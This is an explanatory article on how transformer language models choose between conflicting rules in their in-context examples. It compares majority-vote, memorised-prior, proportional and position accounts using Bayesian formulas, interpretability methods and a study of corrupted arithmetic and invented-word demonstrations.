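# How transformers choose between competing rules in their examples: majority vote, memorised priors and the evidence inside the model

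## Rules learned from examples, and the tools for looking inside a model

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers noticed the ability in GPT-2, and it drew wide attention with GPT-3, which could translate or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples. The examples normally agree with one another. When they disagree, the model still has to produce an answer, and how it chooses one is an open question.

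A puzzle small enough to solve by eye shows the problem. The question mark stands for an unknown operation.

```
8 ? 6 = 14
3 ? 5 = 8
7 ? 2 = 5
9 ? 4 = 13
6 ? 3 =
```

Each complete line is an example, an input paired with an output (papers often call it a demonstration). Three of the examples use addition, and the outlier, 7 ? 2 = 5, uses subtraction. So the answer is 9 by addition or 3 by subtraction. Most people would probably say 9 and treat the outlier as a mistake, though nothing in the prompt marks it as one. The puzzle comes from *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* by Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), who ran four language models on prompts of this kind.

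"Learning" may be too strong a word here. A model that can do this puzzle could already add and subtract before the prompt, and the instruction that Jiao and colleagues put above the examples even lists addition, multiplication and subtraction as the candidates. The examples only show which of these the question mark stands for. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish learning a new ability from "locating" one the model already has, and they regard it as controversial which of the two in-context learning is.

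### Two kinds of conflict

The examples in the puzzle contradict each other. A different conflict arises when the examples are consistent but contradict what the model learned in training. For example, a prompt might read 8 + 6 = 2, 9 + 4 = 5, 7 + 2 = 5, and then 6 + 3. Every example fits subtraction, so the model has to ignore the usual meaning of the plus sign to answer 3. Jiao and colleagues note that most earlier work concerned this second kind of conflict, in tasks such as text classification and question answering, which a model can do reasonably well without examples. They used a question mark because it has no fixed arithmetical meaning that the examples could contradict.

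That precaution helps, but it does not remove the influence of training. A model might favour addition whenever an operation is unclear, because sums are common in text. It would then answer 9 to the puzzle without weighing three examples against one. Testing it with three subtractions and one addition would reveal this bias. Much of the dispute over conflicting examples arises because two explanations lead to the same answer on many prompts: the model may be counting examples, or it may be favouring rules that training made likely. Researchers therefore also study what happens inside the model as it produces an answer.

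### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and what one layer writes stays there for later layers unless one of them erases it. If h₀ is the vector for the original token, and aₖ and mₖ are what the two halves of layer k add, then after L layers the vector is

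h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₗ + mₗ (with l = L).

Because the result is a plain sum, researchers can take it apart and ask how much any one component contributed.

The first half of a layer consists of attention heads, often a few dozen in parallel. Each head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a "query" from the current position and a "key" from that position and each earlier one, scores how well the query matches each key, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average the information it reads from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Separate sets of learned parameters determine which positions a head reads from and what information it moves.

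The second half of a layer is a feedforward block (also called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) associates these blocks with reshaping features and retrieving facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. In the puzzle, the tokens for 9 and 3 each get some of the probability.

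This layout constrains any explanation of the puzzle. The model computes its answer from the vector at the final position, but the evidence is in four earlier lines, and only attention heads can move it to that position, either directly or through positions in between. If the model tallies examples, the tally has to pass through heads, though the arithmetic may well happen in the feedforward blocks. If the model gives the third line too much weight, some head is a plausible cause.

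### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism in a transformer continues repeated patterns. If a text contains the name "Ada Quill" and, a page later, "Ada" again, the mechanism predicts "Quill" next. It requires two attention heads in different layers.

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" writes into each position which token came just before it. The position of "Quill" now carries a trace of "Ada".
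2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" forms a query that matches positions with that trace. It therefore attends to "Quill", the token after the first "Ada".
3. The head copies "Quill" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues worked this out from the weights of a two-layer model without feedforward blocks. A standard transformer needs more than one layer for this, because a single head can compare the current token only with the token it attends to, not with the token before that one. The mechanism also works on random strings of tokens, so it cannot be a store of familiar phrases.

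Olsson and colleagues then went further and proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning in models of every size. Across 34 models, they found that the heads formed during the same short period of training when the models abruptly got better at using earlier text. In small models without feedforward blocks, removing the heads took away almost all of that improvement. They had no such test for their full-scale models, and called the evidence there correlational.

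They also measured in-context learning in an unusual way, as how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. This is very different from solving a task after four examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two measures in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In all but the smallest models, removing induction heads hurt prediction late in a text more than removing the heads that carry task vectors (explained below) did. Accuracy on tasks given by examples depended mainly on the task-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top 2% of task-vector heads lowered this accuracy about as much as removing heads at random.

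Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead trained a billion-parameter model with a training signal that excluded every token an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. Its accuracy at repeating random strings was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. On 34 tasks whose answers the model has to generate, such as naming a country's capital, it scored 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the researchers also kept the right answer from appearing among the examples by chance, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The strong version of the 2022 claim therefore looks hard to sustain, although both models are weak at these tasks and the main comparison rests on one training run each.

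Working through the puzzle by hand leads to a similar conclusion. The last token is an equals sign. The earlier equals signs are followed by 14, 8, 5 and 13, so a head that copies literally would promote those four numbers. All four are wrong, whether the model follows the majority's rule or the outlier's, so literal copying can't fully explain how the model handles conflicting rules. This doesn't rule out a head that carries forward something more abstract, such as the operation each example used.

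### Reading the internal vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors without changing the model. To find where a model represents subtraction, they might collect several hundred prompts, half with a subtraction example and half without, and record the residual stream h at the last token in some layer. They then fit a vector w and a number b so that w·h + b is high for the first half and low for the second, and test the probe on new prompts. If it does well, the property can be read from that layer with a weighted sum. Repeating this for each layer shows roughly where the information appears.

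The probe cannot show whether the model uses the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this the difference between availability and causal use, and adds that the residual stream holds much more than the next-token prediction reveals. In the puzzle, the model has just processed the line 7 ? 2 = 5, and it would be surprising if that left no trace. The trace would be present in a model that counts the examples and chooses addition, and also in a model about to answer 3. Finding both rules inside the model is therefore consistent with every account of how it chooses between them.

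*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can decode from a model and what affects the model's output. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few components, and ranked the components both by how closely they aligned with a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than removing an equal number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe.

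A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can recover. A more powerful classifier may recover it, but it may also learn to solve the task itself from more basic information in the vector.

The logit lens takes the model's final step, which converts the residual stream to probabilities, and applies it at an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. It needs no extra training. Applying it at every layer as the model processes the puzzle would show at what depth 9 or 3 begins to stand out. Typically, the probability is spread over many tokens in early layers and narrows to fewer in later layers.

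However, middle layers may keep information in a format that the final conversion was never fitted to. Barez and colleagues stress this, and also that the method is correlational, so a token that shows up under the lens need not play any part in the computation. If 9 emerges only near the top of the stack, the model may have chosen between the conflicting rules late, or it may have chosen early and translated the choice into an output token late. The logit lens alone can't distinguish these cases. The tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, eases the format problem but is still correlational.

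### Changing the internal vectors

Evidence of what a model uses has to come from interventions. The simplest is ablation, switching a component off and seeing how behaviour changes. Setting an attention head's output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal operation, so Yin and Steinhardt replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts. If ablating a group of heads cuts accuracy from 80% to 20%, three quarters of the performance depended on them in that setting. That figure means little without a control, so Barez and colleagues recommend also ablating random groups of the same size for comparison.

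If ablating a component changes a model's behaviour, the behaviour depends on that component. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish this causal relevance from causal role, which is what the component does. Suppose removing one head changes a model's answer to the puzzle from 3 to 9. The head may have passed on the outlier's rule, given extra weight to the third line whatever it contained, or boosted subtraction on any prompt. Telling these apart requires more prompts, with the outlier in other places and the rules swapped.

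An ablation that has no effect is even weaker evidence. Later components sometimes partly compensate for what was removed, by an amount that varies between inputs, so a head can matter when the model runs normally and yet seem dispensable.

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the corresponding one from another run. For the puzzle, one run would use the prompt above and the other a clean version in which the third line reads 7 ? 2 = 9. Researchers copy a vector from the clean run into the conflicted one, at one layer or one head, and measure how far the output moves:

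recovery = (patched − conflicted) / (clean − conflicted).

With invented numbers, if the probability of 9 is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.3 in the conflicted run and 0.75 after the patch, recovery is 0.45 / 0.6, or 75%. Such a result shows that the difference between the two prompts that matters for the answer passes largely through that spot. (The figure can fall below zero or exceed 100%, and it becomes unstable when the two runs barely differ.)

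Patching does not show what the patched part of the model does with the difference between the two prompts. Hu and colleagues note that results also depend on how researchers construct the second prompt and what they measure. Jiao and colleagues raise a problem specific to conflicting examples: if an early head detects the outlier, patching in its clean output removes the conflict before it reaches any later head. The early head then scores as though it resolved the conflict, when it only signalled that one existed.

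A task vector, which many papers call a function vector, is an internal vector that carries the inferred task and can induce it when inserted into another run. To find the heads that carry one, Yin and Steinhardt ran each model on 100 ten-example prompts per task and averaged each head's output. They then shuffled the answers among the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, replaced a head's output with its average, and measured how far the model moved towards the right answer. A large shift means that the head's average output is enough to restore at least part of the task without usable examples.

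That is strong evidence that a compact summary of the task exists and that later layers can act on it, though it may not be the model's only representation of the task. The method also reveals little about how the model forms the summary. The averaging makes it even less informative about competing rules, because the examples in each of the 100 prompts all agree. A vector built from prompts that contain only addition can make a model add, but we would need to examine mixed prompts to learn whether three additions and a subtraction produce the same vector, a blend of two, or something else.

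## The rival accounts and what each predicts

When a model answers 9 to the puzzle, its answer fits the rule shown in three of the four examples. The simplest explanation is the majority-vote account, in which the model counts the examples for each rule and applies the rule with the most. If this is right, only the count should matter. The account is false if moving the outlier to another line changes which rule the model applies, or if the model adds when three of the four examples show addition but doesn't subtract when three of the four show subtraction.

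On the memorised-prior account, the model treats the prompt as an instance of a rule stored in its weights, and it favours rules that training made likely. The examples show which stored rules fit, but a rule that was common in training should need fewer examples than a rare one. If common and rare rules need the same number of examples across many pairs of rules, the account is wrong.

In the proportional account, the model gives each rule a probability close to its share of the examples instead of settling on one rule. The subtraction answer should therefore get about 25% in the puzzle and 12.5% when seven examples use addition and one uses subtraction. Doubling the number of examples in the same ratio should leave these probabilities unchanged, and the account is wrong if it doesn't.

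According to the position account, the model gives more weight to examples in some parts of the prompt, so an outlier there has more influence. The account would be refuted if moving the outlier did not change the model's output. It supplements the other three accounts, because it does not explain what the model does with the weighted examples.

*Calibrate Before Use*, an early study by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), found three of these tendencies in GPT-3, which leaned towards answers that were frequent in the prompt, answers near its end, and answers common in the training text. After three positive film reviews and a final negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The model was repeating a recent label over a more frequent one. It was not choosing between rules, because all four examples followed the same rule, with good reviews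 labelled positive and bad ones negative. In the arithmetic puzzle, repeating a recent label would favour neither rule.

### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

The prior account goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with first interpreting in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

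Xie and colleagues begin with the training text, where a document usually keeps to one subject and format, which they call its concept. A model that works out the concept from the first few sentences will predict the rest better. Biographies, for example, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", the model makes the same inference and predicts "Polish". It can do this without having seen lists of examples in training, as long as the documents it trained on were coherent.

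In symbols, the model's prediction is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all concepts. The second factor is proportional to p(concept) × p(prompt | concept), the prior times the likelihood. Compare the concept that generated the examples with some rival. After n examples, the rival's weight relative to the true concept is the ratio of their priors times exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the rival fades exponentially, however strong its prior was.

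Xie and colleagues proved that this happens when training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unobserved states generates the tokens. The proof requires each example to carry more information about the concept than the model loses to the unnatural jumps between unrelated examples, such as the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

They also trained small models on artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but stayed flat when the training data contained only one concept. In-context learning failed on prompts from five concepts absent from training. This last result is the paper's best support for calling the rules memorised, at least in models this small. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) complicates that description by showing that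 a transformer can behave like a memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the rules seen in training, or like a generalising one, whose prior covers every rule the data source could have produced.

In this theory, the prior is fixed while the evidence grows with n, so the prior should affect predictions most in short prompts. The theorem also assumes that all the examples share one concept and that this concept gives the prompt a probability above zero. A mixed prompt breaks these assumptions if the rules are exact. Addition gives 7 ? 2 = 5 a probability of zero, and subtraction gives the other three lines a probability of zero, so a Bayesian predictor that considers only these two rules cannot make a prediction unless it allows for some error.

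### One formula for votes and priors

Suppose, then, that one rule is true, and that each example follows it with probability 1 − e and the rival rule otherwise. The prompt has nA examples of rule A and nB of rule B. If A is true, the probability of seeing that pattern is (1 − e)^nA × e^nB. If B is true, it is (1 − e)^nB × e^nA. Dividing the first by the second leaves ((1 − e)/e)^(nA − nB). Multiplying by the ratio of the priors and taking logarithms gives

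log-odds of A over B = log(prior of A / prior of B) + (nA − nB) × log((1 − e)/e).

The first term is the model's initial preference between the rules. The second is the number of examples by which one rule leads the other, multiplied by the weight of each example. When the priors are equal, the first term is zero and the rule with more examples always wins, so a majority vote is a special case of the Bayesian formula.

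With e = 0.1, each example by which a rule leads multiplies its odds by 9. In the puzzle, addition leads by two examples, so the count favours it by 9², or 81 to 1.

| Examples for A and B | e | Odds for A, equal priors | Probability of B, equal priors | Probability of B, proportional account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.1 | 81 to 1 | 1.2% | 25% |
| 7 and 1 | 0.1 | 531,441 to 1 | 0.0002% | 12.5% |
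| 3 and 1 | 0.3 | about 5.4 to 1 | 15.5% | 25% |
| 7 and 1 | 0.3 | about 161 to 1 | 0.6% | 12.5% |

For the model to favour B, its prior odds for B must exceed the odds in the third column. To answer 3 to the puzzle with e = 0.1, it would need a prior that made subtraction more than 81 times as likely as addition, which is a large difference for two ordinary operations. With e = 0.3, a factor of 5.5 is enough, which seems quite possible. But with seven examples against one, the factor must be above 161 even at e = 0.3. So if models often follow a single outlier against seven examples, an ordinary prior over the two rules is unlikely to be the reason, unless the examples count for much less than this formula assumes.

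It helps to think of a prior as worth a certain number of examples. A prior of 9 to 1 for subtraction is worth exactly one example at e = 0.1, which won't overturn a lead of two. At e = 0.3 it is worth about 2.6 examples and does overturn it. The catch is that e is a property of the model. It stands for how unreliable examples tended to be in whatever the model learned from, and nobody can read it off the prompt. (It could even exceed one half, if training taught the model that the rarer of two values is usually right. Then each extra example would count against its own rule.)

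A vote and a prior can therefore work together, and in this formula they normally do. A model might favour addition but also count the examples, switching to subtraction once the subtraction examples outnumber the addition examples by enough. Evidence that more examples change the answer therefore doesn't refute the prior account. Evidence that the model favours common rules refutes only a vote that starts with the rules level, not counting in general.

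An experiment can separate the two terms by running each prompt again with the rules swapped, since a single prompt would fit many combinations of prior and error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model favours addition by 27 to 1 when three additions face one subtraction, and favours subtraction by 3 to 1 when three subtractions face one addition. The odds for addition are then 27 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. Multiplying them cancels the effect of the example counts and leaves the square of the prior odds, 9, so the prior favours addition by 3 to 1. Dividing the first by the second cancels the prior and leaves 81. Between the two prompts, addition goes from two examples ahead to two behind, a change of four, so each example multiplies the odds by 3, which corresponds to an error rate of e = 0.25.

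### From odds between rules to probabilities of answers

The formula gives odds between rules, but a model outputs probabilities for answers, so the odds for a rule can differ from the odds for its answer. If the model treats the final line as another example that may contain an error, subtraction's answer has some probability even when the model assigns addition a probability of 1. With equal priors and e = 0.1, the probability of 3 in the puzzle is (81/82) × 0.1 + (1/82) × 0.9, or about 11%, and it never falls below 10% however many additions are in the prompt.

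At 7 to 1, this predictor gives the outlier's answer 10% and the proportional account gives it 12.5%, so one measurement at that ratio would hardly separate them. A 6 to 2 split would separate them, because this predictor's figure stays at about 10% while the proportional account's rises to 25%.

The proportional account also has a Bayesian version. Suppose a toss of the same biased coin decides the rule for each line, so that no single rule is the true one. The predictor then has to estimate the coin's bias. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how language models update on evidence, uses the standard solution as its reference. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on the next toss, after t tosses with n heads, is (1 + n)/(2 + t). With heads standing for subtraction, this gives 2/6, or 33%, for the puzzle and 2/10, or 20%, at 7 to 1. As the examples accumulate, the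 probability approaches subtraction's share of the examples.

Whether a model takes a vote or responds proportionally may therefore depend on whether it treats the prompt as a single rule with mistakes or as a lasting mixture of two rules. Either response requires a tally of the examples that fit each rule. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) shows how a seven-layer transformer could produce proportional answers in principle. The transformer applies every candidate task to each example's input and marks the task whose result matches the given output. It then averages the marks over all examples and uses the averages to weight the tasks' answers to the query. If the last step instead picked the task with the highest average, the transformer would be taking a majority vote. The construction proves only that suitable model parameters exist, and the large models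 tested in the paper still favoured some tasks when the prompt contained equal numbers of examples of each.

Real models do not match the coin predictor closely either. When models saw one toss per turn in *BayesBench*, smaller ones often kept their predictions too near the middle, while larger ones frequently pushed theirs further towards 0 or 1 than the evidence justified. The larger models' error would make a response that should be proportional look more like a majority vote.

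### When examples count for less, or count unequally

So far each example has counted as one full update, with its size set by e. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) adds a coefficient K that multiplies the number of examples, because one example may be worth more or less than that. With e = 0.1, lowering K from 1 to 0.5 reduces the odds from 81 to 9 when the examples split 3 to 1, and from 531,441 to 729 when they split 7 to 1. Setting K = 1 and e = 0.25 gives the same reduced odds. The example counts alone therefore cannot distinguish a high expected error rate from underweighted examples.

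*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) discounts the evidence from examples more heavily as the prompt gets longer. Its model sets the log-odds equal to a constant, which represents the prior, plus a term that grows as N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples. Across five datasets, the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out probabilities from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. All the examples in a prompt supported the same behaviour, so the fit is not direct evidence about outliers. Applied to mixed prompts with an illustrative α of 0.5, the discount turns odds of 81 to 1 into 9 to 1, and 531,441 to 1 into about 106 to 1, so priors that had seemed absurdly strong start to look plausible.

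Still, a discount that applies to every example equally can't make the outlier win by itself. It shrinks the lead without changing its sign, so with equal priors the majority rule stays ahead. For the outlier to win without help from a prior, it has to carry more weight than the others. If wᵢ is the weight of example i, and sᵢ is +1 when it follows A and −1 when it follows B, the formula becomes

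log-odds of A over B = log(prior of A / prior of B) + log((1 − e)/e) × Σ wᵢsᵢ.

Under the position account, an outlier outnumbered 3 to 1 wins only if it has more than three times the weight of each other example. At 7 to 1, it needs more than seven times the weight.

The weights could fall off with distance from the query. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, fitted such a decay to models' predictions of coin tosses, multiplying the weight of all earlier tosses by a factor γ at each new toss. A γ below 1 fitted better than equal weights, in some cases almost perfectly. Halfway through their test sequence, however, the coin switched from favouring heads to favouring tails. Discounting old tosses makes sense in that case, so the fitted values may not carry over to a prompt with one fixed rule.

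If γ were 0.5, the four examples in the puzzle would have weights of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The outlier is on the third line, so it would lose by 0.5 to 1.375, but if it were on the last line it would win by 1 to 0.875. With γ at 0.5, the final example outweighs all the earlier ones together, however many there are. With γ above about 0.54, an outlier on the last line would lose to the three examples before it.

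Examples can also differ in how much they reveal. The line 2 ? 2 = 4 fits addition and multiplication equally well, so it should not affect a choice between those two rules. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), examples that identified one rule gave higher accuracy than the same number of ambiguous ones. A fair test of the vote account must therefore use equally informative lines. Jiao and colleagues require this in their design, along with independence between examples, and they measure models against an ideal of equal vulnerability at every position.

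*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single layer of simplified attention that labels inputs as +1 or −1 by weighted vote. The layer multiplies each example's label by the example's similarity to the query, adds up the results, and outputs the sign of the total. It works reliably only when outliers make up less than half of the examples. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, adds a gate that reduces the weight of outliers and of examples placed far from the query in the prompt, and it can stay accurate even when most examples are outliers. But the gate learns to recognise outliers by a marker in their inputs. The 7 and 2 in the puzzle contain no such marker, so only the preference for nearby examples would carry over.

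Position effects raise a more basic objection to the Bayesian account. If the examples are exchangeable, their order carries no information, and a Bayesian predictor must ignore it. Yet Xie and colleagues found that accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orderings of the same four examples, in models trained on artificial data they had created. Their approximate formula multiplies one factor per example, so it gives the same result in any order. The differences might come from the unnatural transitions between examples, which the formula leaves out.

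A second test is the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian predictor's next prediction to equal its current one on average. In the coin version of the puzzle, the next line follows addition with probability 2/3. Seeing another addition would raise that to 5/7, and seeing another subtraction would lower it to 4/7. Weighted by the current probabilities, the average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that language models violate this property, and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian, according to the summary in *AutoElicit* (2024). Recency alone would not explain the violation, because the decaying predictor of Gupta and colleagues passes this one-step test.

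That is a good reason to treat the formula as an approximation. A good fit is also weak evidence for the formula. When Arora and colleagues fitted four kinds of curve to small models trained on data like that of Xie and colleagues, the Bayesian curve had an average error of 0.0279, while the three non-Bayesian curves had errors between 0.0268 and 0.0274. The Bayesian curve was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best. It also correctly recovered roughly equal priors for the five concepts. When examples conflict, the formula is still useful for measuring the lean and the value of each example, whether or not the model computes anything Bayesian.

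### Predictions that can tell the accounts apart

The table gives each account in its pure form. The position column assumes a weighted vote with equal priors. "Shift" means a change in the log-odds between the two answers.

| Test | Majority vote | Memorised prior | Proportional | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More majority examples, from 3:1 to 7:1 | Majority wins both times | Outlier wins only if its prior beats the larger lead | Outlier falls from 25% to 12.5% | Outlier weakens unless its place dominates |
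| Same ratio, from 3:1 to 6:2 | Majority wins, by a larger lead | Prior matters less | No change | Depends on where the outliers stand |
| Swap which rule is the outlier | Choice follows the majority, equally strongly | Strength differs, and the choice may not follow | The two probabilities trade places | Choice follows the weights, equally strongly |
| Move the outlier | No change | No change | No change | Answer changes |
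| Remove all examples | No preference | Rule that training made likely | No preference | No preference |
| Probe for the count | Lead readable by the layer where the choice forms | Same | Share readable up to the last layer | Weighted count easier to read than plain count |
| Probe for the preferred rule | Neutral in early layers, then the majority's rule | Likely rule in early layers, then the winner | Graded throughout, tracking the share | Outlier's rule when it has a heavy place |
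| Patch in a clean version of the outlier's line | Same shift on every line | Same shift on every line | Outlier's share drops to zero | Larger shift on heavy lines |
| Patch a part suspected of holding the prior | No such part | Same shift at any count | No such part | No such part |

Removing all the examples seems the most direct way to measure a prior. Gupta and colleagues did this with coins, and every model they tested leaned towards heads before seeing a toss. This is harder with rules, because the model may favour an answer for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as 9 being a common number, so researchers would have to average over many queries. Accuracy is also the wrong measure of a prior. Jiao and colleagues chose tasks on which models perform at chance without examples, to make sure that performance depends on the prompt. But if the three operations are equally frequent in the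 test, a model that always adds will score one third, the same as one that guesses at random.

The rows on probes need more caution than the rows on behaviour because none of the accounts specifies a layer. The accounts imply at most an order of events, which itself depends on how the model is built. For example, if a prior is stored in the final matrix that turns the residual stream into scores, no probe on an earlier layer would find it.

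A probe for the count can also succeed when the model hasn't computed a count. If the vector at the last position carries a separate trace of each example's rule, a linear probe can add up the traces itself, because it computes a weighted sum. The probe for the preferred rule may learn the count instead, because in most prompts the preferred rule is the majority's rule. Researchers need to test it on prompts where the preferred rule differs from the majority's, such as those where the model follows the outlier.

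Jiao and colleagues found both rules represented in the middle layers, which is consistent with all four accounts because each needs the model to represent both rules at some stage. A model can't count a line as a vote for subtraction without first identifying it as subtraction. A Bayesian predictor has to check how well each rule fits every line, including the rule that ends up losing. To give a proportional answer, the model has to represent both rules through to the output. An outlier in a favoured position can only have extra influence if the model retains its rule. The finding counts against the idea that the model discards the outlier's rule as soon as it reads the line, but none of the four accounts proposes that.

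Patching is more promising, but the obvious patch does not separate the two main accounts, the vote and the prior. Replacing the outlier's line with its clean version changes the split from 3 to 1 into 4 to 0. The lead grows from two to four, which at e = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 81, whatever the prior was. Both accounts therefore predict the same shift, and only the position account predicts that the shift depends on the outlier's position. The measurement has to use log-odds because the change in probability looks negligible. With equal priors, the odds rise from 81 to 6,561, but the probability of addition rises only from 98.8% to 99.98%.

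To detect a prior, researchers would look for a part of the model whose replacement shifts the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues produced this kind of shift by adding a vector to the residual stream. Within a moderate range of strengths, the vector moved the log-odds by a roughly constant amount however many examples the prompt contained, and it usually worked in only one or a few layers. This shows that something inside a model can act like a change of prior, but not where the model's own prior is stored. To show that, an ablation would have to remove the model's preference for one rule at every number of examples, including zero.

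## One wrong example among several: what models answer

The behavioural tests in the table need prompts in which one example breaks the pattern, with that example placed on each line in turn. Jiao and colleagues built such prompts for the study that the puzzle comes from. They gave models four, six or eight examples, changed the answer in one, and measured how far accuracy fell. They tested four models, all small by the standards of 2026: Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

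### Two tasks and one changed answer

The arithmetic task, operator induction, comes from *VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text. The task uses single-digit numbers and three possible operations, and the puzzle is an example of it.

In the second task, the model has to work out what the invented word "zandolex" means. Three examples translate "zandolex vundelka", "zandolex plintovar" and "zandolex thovaline" as a purple sheep, scarf and flower, but another translates "zandolex glemorax" as a blue hat. The model then has to give the colour of "zandolex frivenmox", which is purple according to the majority of the examples. The answer appears in the prompt, so a model could find it by copying, which does not work for the sums.

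Jiao and colleagues compared each corrupted prompt with a clean version that differed only in the one answer. They put the wrong answer in each example in turn and repeated this with three random seeds. With four examples, that gave 720 comparisons for the 60 arithmetic questions (60 × 4 × 3) and 1,200 for the 100 invented-word questions. The pairing matters because even correct examples can do harm, which *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) attributes to inputs that look unlike the question. In the paired prompts the inputs stay the same, so a systematic drop in accuracy must come from the changed answer.

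With clean examples the models did well, though not equally well:

| Task | Model | No examples | 4 examples | 6 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator induction | Qwen3 0.6B | 35% | 84% | 88% | 88% |
| Operator induction | Qwen3 4B | 37% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Operator induction | Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 83% | 69% | 75% |
| Operator induction | Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
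| Invented words | Qwen3 0.6B | 3% | 95% | 88% | 91% |
| Invented words | Qwen3 4B | 3% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Invented words | Llama 3.2 3B | 7% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| Invented words | Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

Unlike the other models, Llama 3.2 scored lower on arithmetic with six or eight clean examples than with four. Some of its difficulty with longer prompts therefore isn't caused by conflict between examples.

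### How much one outlier costs

Making one example's answer wrong lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across all cases. The largest loss was 58 points, in operator induction. Accuracy fell in both model families, even with eight examples, seven of which were correct.

The errors also had a pattern. Jiao and colleagues looked at the operator-induction answers that were right with the clean prompt and wrong with the corrupted one. The outlier's rule accounted for 81% of them in Qwen3 4B and 71% in Llama 3.2 3B. A model that switched at random to one of the two other operations would pick the outlier's about half the time, and slips in arithmetic would reduce that share. So the outlier does more than confuse these models. It often supplies the rule they apply. (The percentages cover only the answers that flipped, so they don't mean that Qwen3 4B followed the outlier in 81%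 of prompts.)

### Which accounts fit

A strict majority vote predicts no loss, because the correct rule leads by at least two examples in every prompt. That version is wrong for these models, but a majority vote could still explain the loss at 3 to 1 if the models sometimes misread a line. Suppose each majority line has a 10% chance of being read as an example of the outlier's rule. At least one of the three lines is then misread in 27% of prompts, which is enough for a tie. At 7 to 1, a tie takes three misreadings, and at least three occur in only 2.6% of prompts, so misreading could explain only a small loss with eight examples.

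The memorised-prior account can explain errors at 3 to 1 but has a similar problem at 7 to 1. The formula from the previous section treats examples as independent and equally weighted. If each example multiplies the odds by 3, four clean examples multiply the odds for the correct rule by 3⁴, or 81. Qwen3 4B gets 99% of these clean prompts right, so its prior against any of the three operations can hardly exceed 81 to 1. At 3 to 1, the majority leads by two examples, which multiply the odds by 9. A prior between 9 and 81 to 1 against the correct rule would therefore give right answers on clean prompts and wrong answers on corrupted ones. At 7 to 1, the majority leads by six examples, which multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, too much for any prior within that limit to overcome.

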